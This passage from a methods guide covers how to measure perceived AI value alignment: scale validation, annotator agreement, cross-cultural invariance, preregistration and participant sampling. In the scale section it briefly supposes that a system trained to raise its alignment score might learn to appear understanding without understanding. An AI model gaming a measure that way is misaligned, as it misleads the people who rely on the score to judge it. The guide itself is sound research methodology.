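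3. Participants each viewed one of six scenarios, such as a robot that enforces a patient's health goals against the patient's will, and rated all 106 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An exploratory factor analysis of 518 usable responses reduced the list to 15 items.
4. A second sample viewed new scenarios, and a confirmatory factor analysis tested whether the same structure fitted their answers. Two more items went, which left 13.
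5. They compared the scores with scores on other scales, and between groups whose scores should differ.

Exploratory factor analysis groups items whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that one underlying perception, or factor, drives the answers in each group. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Hegemann and colleagues kept items that loaded at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.20 on the other. They named the first factor value understanding, with items such as "knows why I prefer a certain action", and the second value manifestation, with items such as "led me away from what I wanted".

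Choosing two factors was a judgement call. An eigenvalue measures how much variation a factor accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation in a single item. One common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which would have given eight factors. Another compares the eigenvalues with those from random data and would have given six. Hegemann and colleagues chose two because the eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third and then levelled off. They report all of this, so readers can challenge the choice.

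In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the structure first and test how well it reproduces the correlations in new data. The fit was good by the usual standards. The comparative fit index, which measures how much better the model fits than one that treats the items as unrelated, was 0.969 out of 1. The other two main statistics measure misfit, so lower is better. The root mean square error of approximation, which adjusts for the model's complexity, was 0.058, and the standardised root mean square residual, the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations, was 0.047. These figures slightly overstate the fit, because the researchers made the last two deletions after looking at the second sample's answers.

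The remaining results, for each factor, were:

| Statistic | What it measures | Understanding | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | How consistently people answer a factor's items, normally from 0 to 1 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Average variance extracted | Average share of the variation in an item that the factor explains | 0.510 | 0.658 |
| Correlation with trust | Expected to be positive | 0.595 | 0.637 |
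| Correlation with creepiness | Expected to be negative | −0.449 | −0.538 |
| Correlation with affinity for technology | Expected to be near zero | 0.111 | 0.169 |
| Highest heterotrait-monotrait ratio | Overlap with another scale's items; near 1, the two are indistinguishable | 0.649 | 0.759 |
| Cohen's d, careful and risky car | Gap between group averages, in standard deviations | 0.238 | 0.806 |
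| Cohen's d, right and wrong London | The same | 0.453 | 0.956 |

Papers report Cronbach's alpha more often than any other reliability statistic, and it is the easiest to overrate. For k items, it equals k/(k − 1) × (1 − the sum of the item variances / the variance of the total score), so it rises when items correlate more strongly and when there are more of them. A scale made of five paraphrases of "I liked it" would have an excellent alpha, even though it would measure liking rather than alignment with human values.

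Perceived alignment should correlate with trust (convergent validity) without duplicating it (discriminant validity), and its correlations with other scales fit this pattern. But manifestation overlaps substantially with the part of the trust scale about reliability and competence, where the ratio reaches 0.759, below the conventional limit of 0.85. Users who think a system is competent will tend to rate it as aligned, so a study that uses the scale should also measure perceived competence.

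The known-groups test has a related weakness. One group watched a self-driving car wait for oncoming traffic before turning left, and another watched it take a risk. A third group read a chat in which a travel agent planned a budget trip to London, England, and a fourth read one in which the agent mistakenly planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The scale separated good behaviour from bad in both pairs. But an agent that picks the wrong London is mostly incompetent, so a good test would also need a competent agent with the wrong priorities, such as one that finds a cheap flight to the right city on an airline the user is boycotting.

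The two factors may also partly reflect wording, because all five manifestation items are worded negatively and all eight understanding items are worded positively. Some people misread negative statements or agree with almost everything, and that alone can split items into two groups. Reversing the wording of half the items in each factor would show how much wording contributes to the split.

Even a perfect version of the scale would measure only perceived alignment. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn to appear understanding without understanding. Their participants were English speakers in Britain and the United States who mostly judged videos and texts of interactions, although the definition refers to people who have interacted with the agent themselves. The scale also has no norms, so an average of 3.9 can be interpreted only by comparison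 with another system or condition. Hegemann and colleagues did not include a retest because perceived alignment changes with experience. That is true, but their scenarios were fixed, so a second rating a week later would still have been informative.

There is also a six-item short form, whose scores closely track those of the full version. However, its understanding score no longer clearly separated the two cars, and Hegemann and colleagues tested the short form only on the data they had used to build it.

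### Whether people agree with each other and with themselves

Annotators tend to agree only modestly about which AI response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Their preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35).

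People don't always give the same answer when asked the same moral question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated six of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average. On uncontroversial cases in the second study, the rate was 1% or less. Answers were less stable on cases that participants found harder.

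Choices between AI responses may be even less stable, though the evidence is limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. When Huang and colleagues repeated five dilemmas within a single session, participants chose the same one of four options 69% of the time.

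More descriptive judgements can be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and no rating changed by more than one point when repeated. However, a one-point tolerance is lenient on such a short scale.

Retests help to distinguish consistent disagreement between people from error, which a survey that asks each question only once cannot do. One of the kidney cases split participants' answers almost evenly, 53% to 47%. If everyone had chosen at random, each person would have given their more common answer only about 60% of the time over up to twenty repeats. The actual average was 86%, so most of the split came from people who consistently favoured different patients, and a smaller part from people who wavered.

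Annotators can consistently disagree for reasons other than their values. Zhang and colleagues read samples of response pairs on which annotators disagreed and looked for causes, allowing more than one per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Disputes about safety appeared in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. Most of this disagreement is genuine, but a preference for short answers has little to do with moral values.

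Machine learning researchers have traditionally treated disagreement among annotators as noise and kept the majority's answer. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation in *The Consensus Trap* and argue that this practice discards real differences in perspective. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research on language tasks in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, which simple noise would not explain. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages labelled the implications of Reddit comments, and their apparent disagreements often turned out to be defensible alternative readings.

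High agreement can also mislead. Munir and colleagues describe annotators who give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. Researchers still need attention checks because some judgements are careless, but disagreeing with the majority is poor evidence of carelessness on questions about values. The safest course is to publish every individual judgement, since a majority label for each prompt does not show whether a 56% win rate comes from people who all lean slightly towards B or from two camps with opposite views.

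### Comparing scores across cultures

Researchers need evidence of measurement invariance before they compare different groups' scores on a scale. Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a construct give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. For example, if a laboratory translates the Perceived Value Alignment Scale into Japanese and users in Japan give a chatbot lower scores than users in Britain do, the users in Japan may see the chatbot as less aligned, or the translated items may mean something slightly different.

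Factor analysis models an answer as the sum of an intercept, the person's perceived alignment multiplied by a loading, and error. Suppose the item "can put itself in my shoes" has a loading of 0.8 in both Britain and Japan, but its intercept is 1.0 in Britain and 0.6 in Japan because the Japanese translation sounds more extreme. If a British user and a Japanese user both perceive alignment at 3.5, they would answer 3.8 and 3.4 on average, and the difference would come entirely from the item.

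Researchers usually test for invariance in three stages, each stricter than the last:

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too, which permits comparisons of relationships, such as whether alignment and trust are more closely linked in one country.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are also equal. Only then is it safe to compare averages.

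At each stage, researchers add the new constraint to the model and check how much worse it fits. A common rule of thumb is that the comparative fit index should not fall by more than 0.01. If one or two items fail, researchers can let those items differ between the groups and base the comparison on the rest, as long as they report this.

If people in one country are reluctant to agree with any statement, their scores on every positive item in a factor may drop by the same amount, which the test cannot distinguish from lower perceived alignment. Mixing positive and negative items within each factor would help to reveal this reluctance, which is another reason to revise the scale's wording.

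Hegemann and colleagues don't report an invariance test. One would be useful even within a single country, because "understands the world around us" may mean something different for a car than for a chatbot. Their comparison of two cars is safer than comparing a car with a travel agent would be. A single pairwise question has no factors to test, so laboratories that compare win rates across languages need other evidence, such as an independent translation back into the original language or interviews about how participants understood the question.

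### What to report, and a claim the measure supports

A paper that describes a score as value alignment should report:

- its definition of alignment, and whether that concerns values, goals or preferences;
- whose values are at issue, and whether those people made the judgements themselves or annotators judged for them;
- whether the measure captures perceptions, choices or the system's behaviour;
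- the source of the measure, any changes to its wording, and the populations and settings in which researchers have validated it;
- evidence against the obvious rival explanations, such as length, fluency and perceived competence;
- reliability in the study's own data, including raw and chance-corrected agreement and, if possible, a retest of some items;
- how the authors handled disagreement, with the individual judgements;
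- invariance results for any comparison across languages, cultures or kinds of AI system.

Few studies will have all of this. A small laboratory can't validate a new scale for every paper, but it can always supply the definition and say which evidence is missing.

Suppose the screen in the invented study read "Which response do you prefer?" Then it is sound to claim, as a statement about preference, that participants chose B's response in 56% of comparisons. This narrow claim fits the trial guidelines' template. The paper should also include the sentence "We did not measure whether either model's responses accord with participants' values." If the laboratory wants to keep the word "alignment", it could have participants use both models for their own tasks and complete the 13 items after each. A higher average for B would support the claim that these participants perceived B as more aligned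 with what matters to them.

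## Preregistering the study

Researchers with a sound measure can still reach a false conclusion if they decide how to use it after seeing the data. The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers file a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, design and analysis with a registry before they see any data. Preregistration helps only if the plan is specific and someone later compares it with the paper.

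### How selective analysis produces false positives

Suppose the invented laboratory had asked five questions about each pair of responses: which one the participant preferred, and which was more helpful, honest, respectful and trustworthy. Suppose also that people have no real leaning towards either model on any of them. A test at the 0.05 level then has a 5% chance of giving a false positive, which is a "significant" difference where none exists, and a 95% chance of not giving one. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is:

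1 − 0.95⁵ = 1 − 0.774 ≈ 0.23

If a laboratory tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. With ten outcomes, it is 40%. If the laboratory publishes only the significant outcome, readers will assume the risk was 5%.

In practice, answers to five such questions would be correlated, which would lower the figure. But the laboratory can also vary whom it excludes, which prompts it keeps and when it stops recruiting. If it tests a single outcome after every 48 participants and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive by the 240th participant is about 14%.

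Researchers are p-hacking when they make analysis decisions in pursuit of a significant result, and HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) when they present what they found as what they had predicted. Neither requires bad faith. A researcher may run only one analysis, but choose it because it seemed sensible given the data, and would have chosen another if the data had been different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

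A study that tests five outcomes can keep the overall risk of a false positive at about 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.01 for each. But readers can only apply this correction, or check that the authors did, if they know that there were five outcomes.

Preregistration allows exploratory work, though a common objection is that it lowers the standing of such work. If the laboratory notices that B wins easily on medical prompts and loses on jokes, it can report this as exploratory and test it on new participants. The objection is more serious in human-computer interaction, where researchers often build a prototype and watch how people use it, with no hypothesis in mind. They shouldn't invent hypotheses to fill in a form. They can register only the part that tests a hypothesis, if there is one, and describe the rest as exploratory.

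### What to fix before recruitment

The table lists what a preregistration for an alignment study should specify. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is a short preregistration for the invented study.

| Item | What to fix | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The expected result, its direction and the population | Adults on one recruitment platform will choose B's response over A's more than half the time. |
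| Primary outcome | One number and how to compute it | The share of choices for B in answer to "Which response do you prefer?" Ties are not allowed. |
| Sample size and stopping rule | The number of people and judgements, the reason for it, and when recruitment ends | 240 participants, each judging 10 of 40 prompts (calculation attached). We stop at 240 eligible participants or on 31 March, whichever comes first, and do not compare the models before then. |
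| Exclusions | Rules that a stranger could apply | We exclude and replace anyone who fails both attention checks or finishes in under four minutes. We also report the result with everyone included. |
| Model version | Exact versions, settings and dates | The attached version identifiers, at default settings. On 1 March we generate one response per prompt from each model. We do not regenerate any, including refusals. |
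| Prompts | The full text and how the researchers chose it | The 40 attached prompts, drawn at random from 400 user requests before we saw any responses. |
| Analysis | The estimate, its interval and the rule for interpreting it | B's share with a 95% confidence interval that allows for repeated judgements by the same person and of the same prompt. We say that participants preferred B only if the whole interval is above 50%. Secondary analysis: the same estimate for pairs of similar length (within 10%). |
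| Withdrawn model | What happens if a provider changes or removes a model | If this happens before we have all 80 responses, we discard them and register a new study. Afterwards it makes no difference, because participants see stored text. |

The reason for the sample size belongs in the registration, although the calculation itself is a matter for "Reporting effect sizes and uncertainty".

Storing a model's responses mostly solves the problem of its withdrawal, but this isn't possible when participants talk to a live chatbot for six weeks. The laboratory then has to decide in advance what it will do if the model is withdrawn. It can either stop and analyse the data it has, or continue with a named successor and analyse the two periods separately. If it decides halfway through, the results so far may influence the decision.

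Some registrations are too vague to constrain the researchers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected 38 plans behind early preregistered articles in the journal *Psychological Science*. They had to set aside seven that lacked basic details. Six of these didn't describe the statistical analysis, and three gave no sample size. A good test is whether a stranger with the registration and the raw data would arrive at the same number as the researchers. "We will remove low-quality responses" fails this test, while the exclusion rule in the table passes.

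### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

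Twelve of the later trials also found significant benefits on cardiovascular outcomes other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome at the end, the share of successful trials might have looked much as it did before 2000. This evidence is suggestive but observational. Registration began at the same time as the later period, so the data can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation. However, they accept that better routine care may have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, and they don't claim that registration caused the decline.

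Unless someone checks, registration also does little to stop outcome switching, in which authors drop, add or promote outcomes without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with the trials' earlier protocols or registry entries. A changed outcome counted as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Even so, 58 trials (87%) had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had specified and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial.

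Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to report changes to their planned outcomes. The project was an audit with no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether unregistered trials are worse. But it does show that an alignment conference shouldn't expect much from merely asking for a link to a registration.

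In psychology, the evidence that ordinary preregistration reduces false positives is weak. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effect sizes were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference could easily be chance. The clear differences were in planning. Of the preregistered studies, 55% included a power analysis, compared with 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 rather than 116.

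This comparison is also observational, so the researchers who chose to preregister may have been more careful anyway. In preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis, but in the others they counted almost every test in the results section, including some the researchers may never have cared about. This could hide a real difference between the two groups. Earlier comparisons found fewer positive results in preregistered work, but they included registered reports, which work differently.

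### Deviations from the plan

Most preregistered studies depart from their plans, and most papers don't fully disclose the changes. Claesen and colleagues could check 27 studies in detail. Two followed their plans and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the paper didn't fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusion criteria (12). These numbers may be too low because the raters recorded no deviation when a plan was vague enough to be compatible with the paper. The studies were among the first in psychology to earn a preregistration badge, so practice may have improved since. But *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* used the same assessment tool and found only four papers (28% of its sample) that kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

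Deviating from the registered plan is often the right decision, because assumptions fail, software breaks, and reviewers suggest better analyses. Two of the teams that Claesen and colleagues checked disclosed deviations in just a sentence or two. One had planned to test 80 children and accidentally tested 81. The other excluded four people who had clearly ignored the instructions, explained that the registration didn't cover this, and reported that including them didn't change the results.

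For each deviation from the preregistration, a paper should state the original plan, the reason for the change, whether the researchers had seen the results when they made it, and the result under the original plan if they can still compute it. For the invented study, an entry might read: "Because of a timer fault, we could not apply the four-minute rule to 12 participants. Before comparing the models, we decided to keep them. Without them, B's share is 55.8% instead of 56.0%."

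### Registered reports

A registered report brings peer review forward, so that a journal decides whether to publish a study before the results exist. It has two stages:

1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes while these are still possible. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided that the authors follow the plan.
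2. The authors run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. They can't reject the paper because the results are dull, or reopen the argument about methods.

Registered reports address two weaknesses of ordinary preregistration. Reviewers can catch a vague plan before data collection, and authors have much less to gain from a significant result because publication no longer depends on it.

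According to van den Akker and colleagues' summary, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results for the first hypothesis tested in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary psychology papers. This comparison is again observational. Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for a format that guarantees publication, and careful researchers may be more likely to choose it. Still, it's hard to believe that psychologists predict their results correctly 96% of the time, so selective analysis and selective publication probably explain much of the gap.

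The main drawback of registered reports is that the first stage usually adds several months before data collection can start. This may be too long for a study of one particular chatbot, as the provider could replace it before the reviewers reply. Registered reports suit questions that will still matter after a model is replaced, such as whether people's ratings of respect predict what they choose, or whether a new scale works in Japanese. For a quick comparison of A and B, ordinary preregistration is more realistic.

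### The choices that AI models add

Two recent papers propose forms of preregistration for experiments on language models, so only some of their advice applies to human-subject experiments.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is about studies that use models as participants in behavioural experiments. To show how much the researcher's choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed reverse anchoring, no anchoring, or more anchoring than people usually do. A researcher could choose three models that agreed with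 one another and present them as a robustness check.

In such experiments another run costs pennies and takes seconds, whereas recruiting another 240 participants is expensive and takes several weeks. This makes it harder to rerun a human study until it gives the desired result. But it is still easy to search for favorable materials. The invented laboratory could generate responses to 400 prompts, have a language model judge them, and show participants only the 40 prompts on which B did best. The participants could answer honestly and the analysis could follow the registration exactly, yet the result would be nearly meaningless as a comparison of the two models.

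Vaccaro's template covers exact model versions, settings and prompts, as GUIDE-LLM does. Four other parts of it also carry over to human studies:

- limits on response length;
- a rule for refusals and malformed responses (retry, exclude, or show them to participants);
- the version and instructions of any language model that scores or sorts the data;
- the history of piloting, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

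The piloting history is the most important of these for alignment studies, and the easiest to leave out. A laboratory can legitimately pilot 15 wordings of a question, but readers need to know about the 14 it didn't use.

Researchers in machine learning and language processing may object that they already publish their code, so anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that the code reproduces only the version they chose to publish and doesn't reveal the ones they abandoned. Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated subjects, doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro thinks the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, which seems right because cheap runs let researchers try many versions. Neither objection has much force for human studies. Machine learning researchers also use held-out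 test sets to guard against overfitting, but a study that asks people which response they prefer usually has no equivalent.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to preregister research that uses a language model to label data. Researchers settle the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

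Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where any effect would be false. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was the correct answer about half the time. They ran 11 configurations on up to 20 models and counted a configuration as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The next model failed to repeat the false result in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for diaries. In the part of the study that they preregistered, the next model failed to repeat it in six of seven cases.

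Any fresh test might have provided much of the protection seen in the diary task. There were only 100 pairs of days, and 100 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. If the models had been guessing, about 69% of the "hacks" would have disappeared on the next attempt. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional significance test would have required 59% accuracy rather than 53%. The proposal's logic is still sound, but the experiment doesn't show that a new model works better than new data would.

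The proposal doesn't suit the invented study, whose question is about A and B. Replacing B with the next model released would change that question. But the proposal fits a human study well when a language model is used for measurement, such as labelling participants' conversations as respectful or disrespectful. The laboratory could collect the conversations, register the labelling instructions, and wait for the next eligible model. The proposal could also suit an experiment on chatbots in general, where any model above a stated standard would do.

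Waiting for a new eligible model may not take long. The median wait was about ten days across the four companies that Thomas and colleagues followed. This pace is also a weak reason to skip preregistration, since almost any study with human participants will be about an older model by the time it appears, and filling in a short form adds little to the delay. Fast releases make a rule for model changes more important. SPIRIT-AI, the standard for protocols of clinical AI trials, already requires one, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

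Companies also worry that a public plan could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. They can register under an embargo, which time-stamps the plan immediately but keeps it private until a later date. However, a company could cheat by privately registering ten plans and publishing only the one that worked. Registries have some defences. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes every registration public when its embargo ends. A paper based on an embargoed plan should also state how many related plans the company has registered. The company could still leave a disappointing study unpublished, but once the embargo ended, anyone could see that it had planned the study.

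## Recruiting participants and reporting who they were

In its preregistration, the invented laboratory states how many adults it will recruit from one platform and whom it will exclude. That doesn't settle whose values the result describes. Readers can only work this out if the paper separates four groups of people:

- the target population, about whom the authors want to draw a conclusion;
- the pool, which is everyone the recruitment method could have reached;
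- the people invited, or on a platform with an open listing, the people who saw the study;
- the people analysed, whose answers remain after refusals, dropouts and exclusions.

In the invented study, the target is all humans, the pool is the adults registered with one platform, and the laboratory analyses 240 people. The people lost at each step may have different values from those who remain. People who dislike AI may scroll past a study about chatbots, and people who read English slowly may give up halfway. Readers can't see these losses if the paper reports only the final 240.

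### What each source of participants lets a paper claim

| Source | What the data can support | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues or the authors themselves | Whether the task works and the instructions make sense | Their connection to the project |
| Students | A pilot, or an effect that probably doesn't depend on who takes part | Course, university, and credit or pay |
| Contractors | What a selected and trained workforce prefers under given instructions | Employer, selection tests, training and location |
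| Crowdwork platform | What people who do paid online tasks there prefer | Platform, dates, and filters such as country and approval rate |
| Quota sample | Estimates for a population, if the people recruited in each group resemble the rest of that group | The variables matched and the source of the targets |
| Probability sample | Estimates for a population with a justified margin of error, apart from bias due to refusals | The list sampled from and the response rate |

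In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. These samples are expensive, and many of the people selected decline. But *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI is a much smaller threat to surveys when researchers choose respondents in advance than when respondents can opt in, and almost no threat in face-to-face interviews.

Most alignment studies can't afford a probability sample, and many don't need one. A sample of students is probably good enough to test whether people favour whichever response appears on the left, but it won't show whether Americans think a chatbot should discuss abortion.

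The recruitment platform's name matters more than it used to because Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks, closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Nobody can draw another sample from that pool, so anyone who wants to replicate a study that used it has to match the participants from the paper's description of them, if the paper includes one. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) examined papers from two large AI conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2021, that collected new data through crowdsourcing. Over half of those at NeurIPS and 65% of those at ICLR named MTurk, while over 40% and about a third, respectively, named no platform.

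### How much the sample changes the answer

The most detailed evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which links people's ratings of chatbots to profiles of the raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. Participants filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations each on topics of their choice and rated responses from 21 language models.

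The models' ranking depended on where the raters lived. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among participants in the US, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven places in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because even random samples of 100 people disagreed considerably about the order of the top ten, and dividing 1,500 people by region leaves fairly small groups. The topic also mattered, since one model did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while another did the reverse.

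Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, took each group's favourite, and calculated how well it would suit the wider population. Smaller groups tended to choose worse. Groups of 100 American men chose worse for Americans as a whole than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't white, so a good average can hide a worse result for a minority. No model suited most people. Even the best model for the US sample came first only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

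PRISM participants chose their own topics, which makes it hard to separate differences between people from differences between conversations. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used one set of prompts and responses about gender for all participants. Its 1,095 participants, from the US and Germany, each rated five responses on five qualities. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

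The differences are probably smaller than these percentages suggest. The percentages come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates odds, so "18% less toxic" most likely means 18% lower odds of a higher toxicity rating. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a man's chance would be about 45%. For emotional awareness, 50% among white participants would correspond to about 59% among Black participants. Gaps of this size could still reverse a close result like the invented laboratory's 56%.

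The choice of raters also had a modest effect on trained models. When Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings, scores for toxicity or emotional awareness differed by 3 to 5 percentage points. How they handled disagreement between raters mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority's view.

Other studies have found little or no demographic difference. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), annotators gave about 23,000 judgements on which action was preferable in various scenarios, and their inclinations were consistent across nationality, age and gender. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested whether language models' labels match some groups' labels better than others'. Even where differences were significant, the chance of agreement with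 any group was between 46% and 55%, and the pattern varied between datasets.

Demographic effects seem to be real for some questions and negligible for others, and it's hard to know which in advance. Researchers who record participants' age, gender, country and similar characteristics can check for these effects. If they find no difference, they should report how large a difference they could have detected, because 20 participants aged over 60 can't show that older people agree with everyone else.

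### When demographics are a poor proxy for values

People in the same demographic group often disagree. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. For example, one conservative participant's rating only weakly predicted another's.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) offers a more direct test, in which a language model predicted how different people would rate the safety of AI-generated images. Its predictions barely correlated with people's ratings (0.02) without demographic information, and correlated at 0.23 with it. Demographics helped but left most of the variation unexplained, though a better model could explain more with the same information. *Simulating Public Opinion* similarly argues that demographics alone often can't capture people's opinions, and adds their attitudes and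 moral views to the profiles it gives to models.

If a study depends on participants' values, researchers should ask about them, because a table of ages and genders won't show how those values differ. Kirk and colleagues had participants describe their values in their own words and rate how important various AI behaviours were to them. Most people agreed that factual accuracy was important, but they differed on whether an AI system should reflect their own values. The average rating for that was 54 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 26, so many participants cared a lot about it and many hardly cared at all.

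A few well-chosen questions about participants are enough for most studies. If the prompts are about religion, the paper should report how religious the participants were. Almost any alignment study should report how often participants use chatbots, since 84% of the PRISM participants had already used a language model, directly or through another product.

### How Western the samples are

Audits of related fields find that about three-quarters or more of samples come from Western countries. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) counted 624 Western samples out of 791 (79%), compared with 73% in an earlier audit of human-computer interaction. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In research on how people interact with robots, *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) found that 79% of participants with a reported nationality were Western.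 Convenience is probably the main reason. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) cites a finding that 81% of papers at the CHI conference studied people from the same country as the authors' institution.

An equivalent number for AI research is hard to produce because so few papers describe their participants. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found any demographic information in only 13 of 143 NeurIPS papers that used crowdsourcing (9%). The audits above have the same problem to a lesser degree, and *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* suggests that the true Western share is much higher than its count.

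Recruiting from many countries doesn't guarantee a broad sample. Everyone in PRISM spoke English and did paid online tasks, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews white, Western and educated. Covering several languages is harder. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a preference dataset from five countries in five languages. It is fair to call this a considerable improvement on existing datasets, almost all of which were only in English.

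### Quotas and weights

Researchers can prevent an unbalanced sample by setting quotas before they collect data, or correct for one afterwards by weighting. When they use quotas, they stop recruiting from a group once it has reached its share of the population. Weighting counts people from under-represented groups more heavily. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

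Suppose the invented laboratory wants to describe a country where half of adults are under 45. Its 240 participants, who each made ten choices, turn out to be mostly young:

| Age group | Participants | Choices for B | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 180 | 1,080 of 1,800 (60%) | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 45 and over | 60 | 264 of 600 (44%) | 25% | 50% | 2.00 |

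The unweighted result is 1,344 of 2,400, or 56%. The weighted result is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 44% = 52%. The laboratory's headline result depended partly on the ages of the people who signed up, and older participants preferred A.

Weighting reduces precision, because the estimate depends heavily on 60 people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 240² / 320 = 180. A quota of 120 people from each age group would have avoided this loss.

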